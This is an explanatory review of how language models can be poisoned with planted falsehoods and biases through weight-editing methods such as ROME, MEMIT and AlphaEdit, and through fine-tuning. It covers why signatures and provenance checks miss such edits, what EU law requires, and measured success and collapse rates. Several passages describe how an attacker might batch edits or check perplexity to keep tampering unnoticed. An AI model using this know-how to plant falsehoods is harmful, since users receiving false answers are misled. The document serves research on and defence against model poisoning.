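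A signed model can still contain malicious edits. An insider can edit a model before the company signs it. If an owner had accepted an altered file from the conversion bot in 2024 and then signed it, the signature would have been valid. An attacker with a lookalike account can also sign models with their own key, and the check will succeed unless the user notices that the key belongs to someone else.

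A provenance record describes how a model was made, including the base model, training data and code. In its simplest form it is only a statement by the publisher, and a signature on it proves who made the statement, not whether it is true. Huynh and Hardouin explain that repeating the training to verify the record rarely works. Small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much.

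AICert, Mithril's proposed product, was meant to use secure hardware to produce cryptographic proof that a specific model came from specific code and data, without anyone having to repeat the training. If such a system works, an edit made after training would be detectable because the edited weights would no longer match those in the proof. The proof still wouldn't show that the data were true, so a developer could feed false texts to a legitimate training program and receive a valid proof.

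All three tools are weakest when the publisher openly says that the model differs from its base. Youssef and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a model for summarizing news and truthfully claims to have fine-tuned it on a large collection of articles. The model summarizes well, but the attacker has also added a few falsehoods. Its hash differs from that of the base model, as it should after fine-tuning. The signature is genuine because the attacker is the publisher. The provenance record lists the real base model and the real articles but omits the step that added the falsehoods. Every check succeeds because none can establish that the claimed training was the only thing that changed the weights.

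The user of such a model has to trust the publisher, test the model's answers, or compare its weight matrices with those of the base model to look for traces of an edit. Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites or third parties to verify that a published model results solely from the training its publisher describes. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits, rewarded with better placement on the site. A badge might make honest publishers more open, but a malicious publisher can go without the badge or declare only the harmless changes.

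The most ambitious suggestion from Youssef and colleagues is a model that only authorized people can edit. Its developer would train it so that any edit made without a secret key ruined its general abilities, which would make the tampering obvious. This would protect users even if they knew nothing about the publisher. Youssef and colleagues present the idea as a direction for research and admit that it may be difficult to achieve.

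### What EU law requires

Youssef and colleagues single out the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, for addressing malicious changes to models. They found that most other rules, including China's 2023 measures on generative AI, mainly cover training and training data, if they address risks at all.

Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. Planting a fact in an open-weight model that a company then builds on seems to fit that description. An edit by the company's own employee is less clearly covered, because the main duty is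 limited to attempts by third parties.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by use. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the duty would probably cover the bank's loan system in the backdoor example. It normally would not cover a general chatbot that answers questions about history. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

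The provider of the high-risk system must meet the requirement. The bank's supplier would have to protect its system against a poisoned base model, but Article 15(5) doesn't oblige a site that hosts open-weight models to inspect them for edits. It also lets the provider choose its safeguards and doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular test for planted facts.

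## How well does a single planted fact take hold?

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a single ROME edit usually changes the answer to the question the attacker targeted. The change carries over less reliably to other wordings and other names for the subject, and only occasionally to conclusions that depend on the planted fact. Success rates vary with the model and the falsehood, and changing only the scoring method can shift them by more than 40 percentage points.

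### Common and specialist falsehoods

Chen and colleagues made single edits to five models: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and the simplest form of in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the input without worked examples.

Half of the researchers' 200 falsehoods contradict everyday knowledge, such as the claim that the lime in a bottle of Corona beer kills bacteria. The other half use rare technical terms, for example that rhyolite, a volcanic rock, exudes the mineral glauconite. The researchers asked each edited model for a short answer and had GPT-4 judge whether it meant the same as the planted one. They also asked the models the same questions before editing, since a model may already repeat a popular falsehood.

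After a ROME edit, the models gave the planted answer at these rates, in per cent:

| Model | Common: efficacy | Common: generalization | Common: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalization | Specialist: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
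| Alpaca-7b | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

Llama3-8b gave the planted answer to the standard question for 90 of the 100 common falsehoods, up from 1 before editing. Alpaca-7b did so for only 45. Results varied even more with fine-tuning, which planted 88 per cent of the common falsehoods in Llama3-8b but 29 per cent in the older Mistral model. In-context editing was more consistent, reaching at least 94 per cent on every model except Llama3-8b, where it reached 76. For the two methods that change the weights, the success rate on one model doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. Each group had 100 falsehoods, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

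Some of the reworded questions make the test too easy. One asks what people claim vaccines contain, so a well-informed model could truthfully repeat the rumour that they contain microchips. Even before editing, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to 10 of the 100 reworded questions about common falsehoods.

Chen and colleagues conclude that common falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. Their figures support this best for portability, where common falsehoods did better in all 15 combinations of model and method. On the standard question, they did better in only 9.

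Part of the portability gap may come from the wording of the questions. "Immunizations" is a fair substitute for "vaccines", but the specialist questions replace "tachyons" with "hypothetical particles" and "cytoplasm" with "cell gel". A model may miss the planted answer to those questions because it doesn't connect the new phrase with the subject. Mao and colleagues also found that common falsehoods took hold better, but they drew on Chen and colleagues' dataset, so their result is not fully independent.

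### One biased sentence

A planted bias has the same triple form as a planted fact, with a description of a person as the subject. In one of Chen and colleagues' 127 test items, a woman and a man are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked for the secretary's gender. The scene doesn't indicate it, so the right answer is "unknown", but the edit makes the model answer "woman". After editing with ROME, Llama3-8b gave the planted answer to 92 per cent of the gender questions, up from 44 per cent, and to all of the race questions, up from 15 per cent.

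A biased edit can also affect answers to unrelated questions. The researchers planted five biased sentences, one at a time, for each of five topics: gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. After each edit, they asked ambiguous questions about all five topics. Their bias score was how often the model gave a definite answer instead of saying that it couldn't tell. ROME and fine-tuning raised the score on most topics, while in-context editing had much less effect. For instance, when asked which of two shoppers was a thief, Llama3-8b answered "unknown" before the edit about secretaries but picked one by race after it.

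How far the bias spread depended heavily on which sentence was used. Across different gender-bias sentences planted in Llama3-8b, the scores on race questions had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning. Five sentences per topic are too few to establish what a typical biased edit does.

The bias score also counts every definite answer as biased, whether or not it follows a stereotype. Since these edits replace "unknown" with a definite answer, they may make the model guess where it used to abstain. A model that guesses who committed a theft is harmful whether the cause is a spread of prejudice or a general loss of caution, but to tell the two apart, researchers would also need to plant neutral guesses, such as that the secretary is the taller of two people.

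Mao and colleagues cite *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that biases from editing can persist and become hard to control. This finding is consistent with the spread to unrelated questions, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

### Questions that take several steps

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also conclude that it is in Italy. Mao and colleagues tested whether edited models make such inferences. Besides direct questions, they used 3,000 questions that each combine two to four claims, including planted falsehoods.

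The researchers scored the multi-step questions in three ways. The first score is the share of planted facts that the model recalls when asked about each one separately. The second is its average accuracy on all the single steps, including those that rely on unedited facts. The third is the share of final answers that are correct, which after an edit should mean that they follow from the planted facts. The researchers asked each multi-step question in several wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

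The table below shows Llama3-8B-Instruct's scores after editing, in per cent. The first column combines efficacy and generalization because it covers both the standard question and its rewordings.

| Method | Direct questions | Portability | Locality | Planted facts recalled | Single steps correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 100 | 59.4 | 21.0 |
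| MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 92.0 | 56.7 | 16.1 |
| IKE (in-context) | 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE (external memory) | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 59.6 | 47.9 |

ROME raised the success rate on direct questions from 22 to 99 per cent. In the multi-step test, the model recalled every planted fact, but its share of correct final answers rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 per cent.

The scores from before the edit are hard to interpret, so the scores after editing are safer to use. A model should hardly ever give an arbitrary falsehood before anyone has planted it, and Chen and colleagues' figure for the same model was 1 or 2 per cent. Mao and colleagues' 22 per cent before the edit may include partial credit for answers that share some words with the planted one. Or they may have scored the unedited model against the true answers, in which case the rise from 15.6 to 21.0 per cent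 would compare reasoning from true facts with reasoning from planted ones and would mean little.

The 21 per cent includes only final answers that followed from the planted facts, so some of the remaining 79 per cent may also have been wrong.

Some of the failures come from unedited facts. The model recalled all of ROME's planted facts but answered only 59.4 per cent of the single steps correctly, so it must have missed many of the facts that were not edited. If every step succeeded independently at that rate, the mix of two-, three- and four-step questions would give about 24 per cent correct final answers, which is close to ROME's actual score.

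But errors on single steps can't be the whole explanation. WISE had almost the same accuracy as ROME on single steps but more than twice as many correct final answers, although its lead was much smaller on Mistral-7B. IKE also beat ROME on final answers on all five open models in the comparison, even though it planted fewer facts successfully on most of them. This suggests that a model can combine a fact in its input with other facts more easily than one that ROME has written into its weights.

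ROME did better on another set of questions, in which the edits reflect real changes in the world over time. After these edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the correct final answer to 45.6 per cent of the questions. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to these updates being more plausible given what the model has already learned. However, some of the improvement is probably due to the questions requiring fewer steps, since 76 per cent of them combine only two facts, compared with 38 per cent in the other set.

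### Planted medical falsehoods

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical statements by changing one weight matrix, much as ROME does. Their main test covered 1,025 statements.

The researchers probably edited these facts separately, not together in one model. They report averages before and after "each attack" and describe making the change for "only one specific statement". Each update also writes a single fact and has the same one-column, one-row form as a ROME edit. The study is therefore best read as 1,025 trials with one planted fact each, and it is weak evidence about a model that contains a thousand falsehoods at once.

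After an edit, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose sharply, both for the original sentence and for paraphrases. The researchers then let the models write freely about different aspects of each planted fact. After one edit, GPT-J described in several contexts nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Across the whole set, the models' writing was significantly closer in meaning to the planted statements than before the edits, as measured by a text-comparison program.

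Han and colleagues conclude that the models had incorporated the falsehoods into their internal knowledge and could reason with them, but their evidence for reasoning is thin. When they planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" became more frequent in the model's writing. A model could produce such words just because the edit linked "aspirin" with "cancer", without drawing any conclusion from the claim. The similarity test also detects a change of topic, and its very small p-value shows that the change was not due to chance but doesn't show how large it was.

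The researchers also wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the United States medical licensing exam. An edited Llama-3 8B answered 36.0 per cent of the questions differently from the original model. The researchers say they compared the original with "a version" of the model, which might mean that a single model contained all the falsehoods. If so, general damage to the model could explain some of the changed answers. The figure also counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another or to the right one.

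Han and colleagues' method beat fine-tuning on all four of their measures, including portability. But Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning had better portability than ROME on Llama3-8b, scoring 86 per cent on common falsehoods to ROME's 72. The ranking of methods evidently depends on how researchers set them up and test them.

### Tests that flatter editing

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests greatly overstate how well editing works. Earlier work reported success rates of about 96 per cent. In more realistic tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods averaged 38.5 per cent when making one edit at a time.

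Their main criticism concerns teacher forcing, a test method in which the testing program supplies parts of the correct answer as the model goes along. Suppose the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The program gives the model "Wilhelm" and checks whether it predicts "Conrad". Then it supplies "Conrad", whatever the model predicted, and checks for "Röntgen". In normal use, a model has to continue from its own words, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

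The usual tests have three other weaknesses. They reuse the exact question from the edit, without the instructions that often surround a question in practice. They give partial credit when some of the words match. And they cut off the answer at the length of the expected one, which hides anything the model would have added.

Yang and colleagues tested ROME on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions, and the score fell as the test became more realistic. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

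| Test | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 |
| Instructions placed before the question | 93.0 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 |
| Another language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 55.6 |

The largest drop came from letting the model finish its answer. Edited models often gave the new answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. In one example, the model wrote Röntgen's full name three times in a row. This would matter less to an attacker than to a developer, because the user would still see the planted name. However, the repetition might make the user suspicious.

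The 38.5 per cent average also understates how well ROME can work for an attacker. The average includes GRACE, an external-memory method that scored only 1.2 per cent. The questions came from ordinary quizzes and search queries, and the edits corrected the model's mistakes instead of planting false answers. CounterFact's deliberate falsehoods are closer to malicious edits. On those, ROME's score for Llama-3-8b fell only from 99.9 per cent in the usual test to 87.7 per cent in the realistic one.

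That is close to the 90 per cent that Chen and colleagues found for common falsehoods on the same size of Llama 3 model. They also let the model write its own answer and had another model judge it, although they asked for a short phrase, which would have hidden some of the repetition. Together, the two studies make a success rate of nearly nine in ten plausible for direct questions about well-known subjects on this model. Rewording the questions lowered the rate to 49 per cent in Yang and colleagues' realistic test and 70 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test.

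Mao and colleagues' scores for WISE look less reliable. They found 100 per cent success on direct questions with Llama3-8B-Instruct. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test on CounterFact, WISE succeeded only 21 per cent of the time with Llama-3-8b, mainly because the model gave the intended answer and then added errors. Both studies used the EasyEdit software library, but Mao and colleagues define success only as producing the planted answer, so it isn't clear how many answers with added errors they counted as successes.

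The two studies also differ on side effects. Yang and colleagues report that single edits had consistently good locality, meaning that they left unrelated answers largely unchanged, whereas Mao and colleagues found that ROME left only 42 per cent of supposedly unrelated answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues took their control questions from zsRE, which covers such widely scattered facts that testing them reveals little damage. If Mao and colleagues asked about more closely related facts, that would help explain their lower score, but the damage would still make an attack easier to notice.

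### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

A model might repeat a planted fact when asked directly but ignore it in other tasks, or drop it as soon as someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure how well a planted fact takes hold, which they call "belief depth". A fact counts as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

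They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters as the models Chen and colleagues edited. They planted 24 false claims that ranged from plausible to absurd. One of the milder ones was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they compared a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on invented documents. For the fine-tuning, another language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that supported the claim, and the researchers trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

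The researchers tested whether the model used the cake claim by asking it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. None of these tasks involves a direct question about the right baking temperature. They then challenged the model. In one test, they told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

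AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often planting one aspect or consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent with it. The system prompt worked well in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Fine-tuning produced the deepest beliefs, and the model defended some of the claims in debate with details from the invented documents. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

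This was a hard test for AlphaEdit because each claim came with a background story of several paragraphs, which the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits. The result therefore doesn't show how deeply AlphaEdit can implant one short fact about the Eiffel Tower. The researchers also tried giving AlphaEdit several rewordings of every sentence, but this brought no consistent improvement, so repeating an edit in different words doesn't seem to be enough to deepen it.

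An attacker who wants a model to hold a falsehood deeply would probably do better with fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim to generate the training documents with one commercial model, and estimate that a cheaper model would reduce this to $16. Training on the documents also takes far more computing power than a ROME edit.

The success of fine-tuning depended a good deal on how plausible the false claim was. The probability that the original model assigned to the claim explained about 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of success. Chen and colleagues found that common falsehoods took hold at least as well as specialist ones, even though they contradict everyday knowledge. The two findings are compatible because many of those common falsehoods are popular rumours, which probably appeared in the models' training data and so were familiar despite being false.

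The researchers also tested the model's internal vectors with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probes classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Passing this test doesn't prove that a belief is deep, because prompted models passed it but stopped asserting many of the claims under pressure. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible of the fine-tuned ones.

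### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to bring up facts that contradict a planted one. Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false claims.

None of four methods of lengthening the model's reasoning, such as asking for up to 30 steps of thought or setting a fixed length, consistently reduced its belief in the planted fact. Beyond about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself. In one case it mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still chose the planted 450°F. If the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely changed it later.

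Mao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, with falsehoods supplied in the input. Using PokeMQA, an in-context method designed for multi-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave the final answer that followed from the planted facts in 70.1 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 63.2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. They suggest that stronger reasoning may sometimes help a model carry a planted fact through several steps to a conclusion.

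Neither experiment used ROME or a similar method to change a reasoning model's weights. Such an edit should leave more contradictory facts in place than training on thousands of supporting documents would. A model that recalled the Seine and the Champ de Mars while reasoning about the Eiffel Tower might therefore answer "Paris" despite the edit. These results can't show how often that would happen.

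### Why the answer changes but the surrounding beliefs don't

ROME's effect is narrow largely because the edit depends on the key for the subject's name. A question that contains "Eiffel Tower" produces that key or a very similar one. If a question refers to the tower only as the landmark that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair, the model may not identify it until a later layer, after the vectors have passed through the edited matrix, and then the edit has little or no effect.

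A model also draws on more than a single record of the tower's location. Its training data includes many texts that place the tower in France, beside the Seine or near a particular metro station, and it can learn each of these facts separately. Changing the city leaves the others in place. ROME's calculation doesn't target them or require the model to put the tower in Italy as well.

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and varied how different the documents were from one another. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as a wide variety of documents on direct questions, but much worse on the indirect tests. Apparently, repetition is enough to change an answer, but related answers change only if the training documents present the claim in many settings.

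The same researchers found that complicated facts are especially difficult for AlphaEdit. The key for a subject also encodes all the words before it, so if the sentence includes a lot of background, the edit becomes tied to that background as well as to the subject. With too little background, the model fails to connect edits that belong to the same story. They got the best results with short subjects and objects placed close together, which suits a simple claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" much better than a detailed political rumour.

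A narrow edit is enough for some attacks. If an attacker changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model, a student who asks only where the tower is will get the false answer. But someone who then asks for directions may get an answer that mentions the Paris metro. To keep the model's answers consistent, the attacker would also need separate edits for the country, the river and the metro station.

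## How many edits can a model absorb before it visibly degrades?

Keeping one falsehood consistent can take several edits, and an attacker may want to plant more than one. How many edits a model can take depends on the method and on what counts as damage. On GPT-J, the original ROME code tended to break the model somewhere between 100 and 1,000 successive edits. AlphaEdit has held up through about 3,000 edits on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the developers of some newer methods report 5,000 or 10,000. MEMIT planted 10,000 facts in a single batch as early as 2022. But most of these figures come from tests that compare the probabilities of two given answers instead of having the model write its own, so they probably overstate what an attacker would achieve.

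### Three different ceilings

As edits accumulate, later ones can overwrite earlier ones, so that planted facts stop working. Unrelated facts can also change, and the model can lose general abilities, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, until it writes nonsense. No single number of edits marks the limit, because one of these problems can appear long before another.

When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, efficacy was 99.4 per cent, but the model could no longer generate usable text. With MEND, a meta-learning method, by contrast, the edits had hardly any effect on the model, so its locality score after 10,000 edits was 83.0 per cent, almost the same as the unedited model's 83.5.

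CounterFact's tests only compare two probabilities, so a model whose probabilities had become arbitrary would pass each test about half the time. After 10,000 ROME edits made one after another, GPT-J scored 50.2 per cent on efficacy, 50.4 on generalization and 50.2 on locality. These scores are close to 50 per cent because the model was in effect guessing, not because half of the edits had survived.

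### Ten thousand facts in one batch

MEMIT did far better at the same scale. Meng and colleagues removed edits that contradicted one another and planted the remaining falsehoods in one batch, with these results in per cent after 10,000 edits:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 98.9 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
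| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 97.2 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 70.8 |

Almost all the planted facts passed the test, but locality fell by about ten points, meaning that the edits disturbed roughly one neighbouring fact in ten. GPT-NeoX is more than three times the size of GPT-J but absorbed the edits no better. A run of 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours on a workstation, using code that the researchers describe as naive and easy to speed up.

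These figures cover the planted facts and their neighbours. To assess general ability, Meng and colleagues measured how repetitive the model's text was and found little change. That is reassuring only if a damaged model would have produced noticeably more repetitive text.

### Single edits that break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, showed that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary human text. GPT-J's perplexity rose from about 50 to more than 184,000 after its worst single edit, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 75 to 52 per cent, close to guessing.

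They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000. By this standard, they found 85 facts in CounterFact that broke GPT-J, 77 that broke GPT-2 XL and 21 that broke Llama2-7b. For the two GPT models, the subject of the edit was usually a single common word at the start of the sentence, such as "Canada" in an edit that moved the country from NATO to FIFA. For Llama2-7b, it was usually a name that ended in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

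The standard editing measures can miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity to 6,275 but left its locality score perfect, while another reduced the locality score to zero and did no general damage. The repetition measure that Meng and colleagues used for MEMIT looked fairly normal in the collapsed model, so it is weak evidence that general ability survives 10,000 edits. A defender can check perplexity with little compute, however. Yang and colleagues screened tens of thousands of edited models using only 50 sentences.

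They then made 107 edits in sequence, using either the facts that had caused collapses or normal ones. Nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed within 60 edits on the first set. On the normal facts, ROME raised Llama2-7b's perplexity only from 37.3 to 37.5.

In the normal sequence, 107 MEMIT edits made one at a time cut Llama2-7b's score on a set of real search questions from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent, although the researchers write that both MEMIT and ROME preserved the model's capabilities. With ROME, the score was still 17.3 per cent. Llama2-7b could therefore absorb well under 107 of these MEMIT edits before losing most of that ability.

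### Gradual decline, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested much longer sequences of edits. They drew four random lists of 1,000 falsehoods from CounterFact and wrote each list into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time. As they edited, they checked whether new edits worked, whether earlier ones still held, and how well the model did on four standard language tasks.

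With ROME, the model declined in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, changed more neighbouring facts and got worse at the language tasks. Then a single edit made it lose almost all the planted facts, fail the tasks and stop taking new edits reliably. Depending on the list of edits, this happened as early as the 100th edit or as late as the 1,000th.

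Gupta and colleagues call such a change a disabling edit. It did the same damage when they made it on an unedited model, so the earlier edits were not the cause. On average, it moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

The number of model-breaking facts that Yang and colleagues found fits this timing well. If 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 records break GPT-J, a random sequence of edits has about a one-in-three chance of including one of them in the first 100, an even chance by about 180, and a 98 per cent chance by 1,000. An attacker who planted a dozen facts would very probably avoid them all, and could check the model's perplexity afterwards for signs of damage.

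Meng and colleagues found a much lower limit for ROME. On GPT-J, it did well with 10 edits but had begun to degrade at 32. The two findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues scored all the edits together at the end, whereas the near-perfect success rate in the forgetting study applies to each edit just after it was made. An attacker should care about the score at the end, since people will use the model after all the edits have been made.

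MEMIT lasted longer than ROME in the same one-at-a-time test. On GPT-J, it broke down after about 1,400 edits, and until then the model forgot about a third as many earlier facts as it did with ROME. No single MEMIT edit was enough to disable a previously unedited model. GPT-J also kept its scores on the language tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

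Gupta and colleagues chose CounterFact because of a problem with zsRE, whose edits are written as questions and answers. When they edited a fact in that form and then asked the model to complete an ordinary sentence about it, the new answer failed to appear about 70 per cent of the time. This casts some doubt on another MEMIT result, an efficacy of 96.7 per cent after 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, because the model may have given the new answers mostly when asked the expected questions.

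### A fault in ROME's code

The sudden collapses turned out to come from a programming error. ROME's formula uses the subject's key in several places, and its designers intended k, the key averaged over random preceding snippets, in all of them. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used a different key in some of those places. This was k°, the key from the bare sentence with nothing in front. The program therefore computed

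ΔW = (v\* − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

For most subjects the two keys are similar and the mistake does little harm. But when the subject is the first word of the sentence, nothing comes before it, while the averaged key always comes from text in which other words precede the subject. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the keys differ greatly in the cases that break a model. The denominator can then be close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

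The toy memory from the worked example shows the effect. Let the averaged key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0) as before, but let the bare key be (0.05, 1). The denominator is now 0.05 instead of 1, and the edited matrix becomes [[0, 0], [20, 1]]. It returns the requested (0, 2) for the bare key, so a test on that key would pass. But it returns (0, 20) for the averaged key, which is ten times too large, and (0, 12.8) instead of the correct (0, 2) for the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). In a real model, such oversized outputs feed into all the later layers.

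Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli corrected the code by using the averaged key throughout, and called the result r-ROME. They then made 5,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J with each version. The original code ended with an efficacy of 62 per cent and a locality of 52 per cent, not far from guessing, while r-ROME ended with an efficacy of 98 per cent and a locality of 60 per cent. When they made each of the same edits on a fresh copy of the model, r-ROME's locality was 81 per cent, so making all the edits in one model lowered it by about 21 points.

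"Rebuilding ROME" describes r-ROME as allowing large-scale sequential editing without loss of performance. The method removed the disabling edits, but according to the paper's more cautious limitations section, general abilities still decline and the weights still drift as edits accumulate.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* also describes a repair, C-ROME, which keeps the model stable when planting the facts that had caused the collapses. However, these edits worked only when the tester put random words before the question, and even then generalization was 17 per cent on GPT-2 XL and 33 per cent on GPT-J. An attacker can't rely on users to do this, so a few facts remain hard to plant with C-ROME even though they no longer break the model.

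The repairs that Youssef and colleagues cite dealt with the sudden collapses, but the slow decline has proved much harder to fix.

### Why the damage accumulates

Each ROME edit adds to the matrix the product of a column a and a row uᵀ. The column is the correction, v\* − Wk, and the row is scaled so that uᵀk = 1 for the edited key. For any other key k′, the output moves by a(uᵀk′). The number uᵀk′ is therefore the share of the correction that leaks onto k′. In the toy memory, the key (0.6, 0.8) received 0.6 of the Eiffel Tower's correction. After n edits, the total disturbance is

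a₁(u₁ᵀk′) + a₂(u₂ᵀk′) + … + aₙ(uₙᵀk′)

As an invented example, suppose each edit also shifts the same unrelated fact by 2 per cent of a full correction. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. It reaches 20 per cent of a full correction after 100 edits and 100 per cent after 2,500. If the shifts all point the same way, the total reaches 100 per cent after 50 edits. A model can therefore seem unharmed by any one edit and still fail after a long sequence. Later edits also degrade facts planted earlier, because those depend on the same matrix as the true ones.

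The accumulated updates also increase the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that locate-then-edit methods make the norm of the edited matrix grow disproportionately. The edited layer then produces larger outputs, and because every layer adds its output to the same vector, that layer has more influence on the answer. This effect, which they call "importance hacking", helps a planted fact outweigh what the other layers contribute, but it also outweighs contributions unrelated to the fact.

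The forgetting study offers a related explanation. Training fits a model's layers to one another, but editing changes only one or a few of them. The further an edited layer drifts from its original weights, the less useful its output is to the later layers. In the experiments with ROME and MEMIT, this distance rose slowly at first and then jumped at the point of collapse.

MEMIT damaged GPT-J much less when it computed edits jointly. When it edited one fact at a time, the model broke down after about 1,400 edits. In batches of 100, efficacy was still 98.6 per cent after 2,000 edits, though locality had fallen to 63.6. With 10,000 edits in a single batch, locality was 73.7, ten points higher despite five times as many edits. The experiments differ in other details, but the pattern suggests that an attacker who can plant all the falsehoods in a single batch would do less visible damage to the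 model.

AlphaEdit's projection reduces the leaks by keeping uᵀk′ close to zero for the protected keys. Regularization instead limits their size by penalizing large changes to the weights. Neither method allows unlimited edits, because keys with a few thousand entries have only a few thousand independent directions, and ordinary text already uses many of them. As edits use up the rest, new ones have to overlap with earlier edits or conflict with the constraints that protect the old facts.

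### How far AlphaEdit goes

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. The results for Llama3-8B, in per cent, show why the method attracted attention:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

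Llama3-8B was much less tolerant of MEMIT than GPT-J, although it is larger and newer. Fang and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on six language tasks. Its scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were approaching zero after 2,000 edits with the rival methods.

Editing damaged neighbouring facts more than it damaged performance on the language tasks. AlphaEdit's locality on Llama3-8B fell by almost 22 points, so about one neighbouring fact in five had become wrong by the 2,000th edit. The projection protects a sample of keys, which may not include the neighbours of an edited subject. A defender who ran only general benchmarks on such a model would see nothing unusual, but would have a fair chance of noticing the damage by asking about subjects close to the edited ones.

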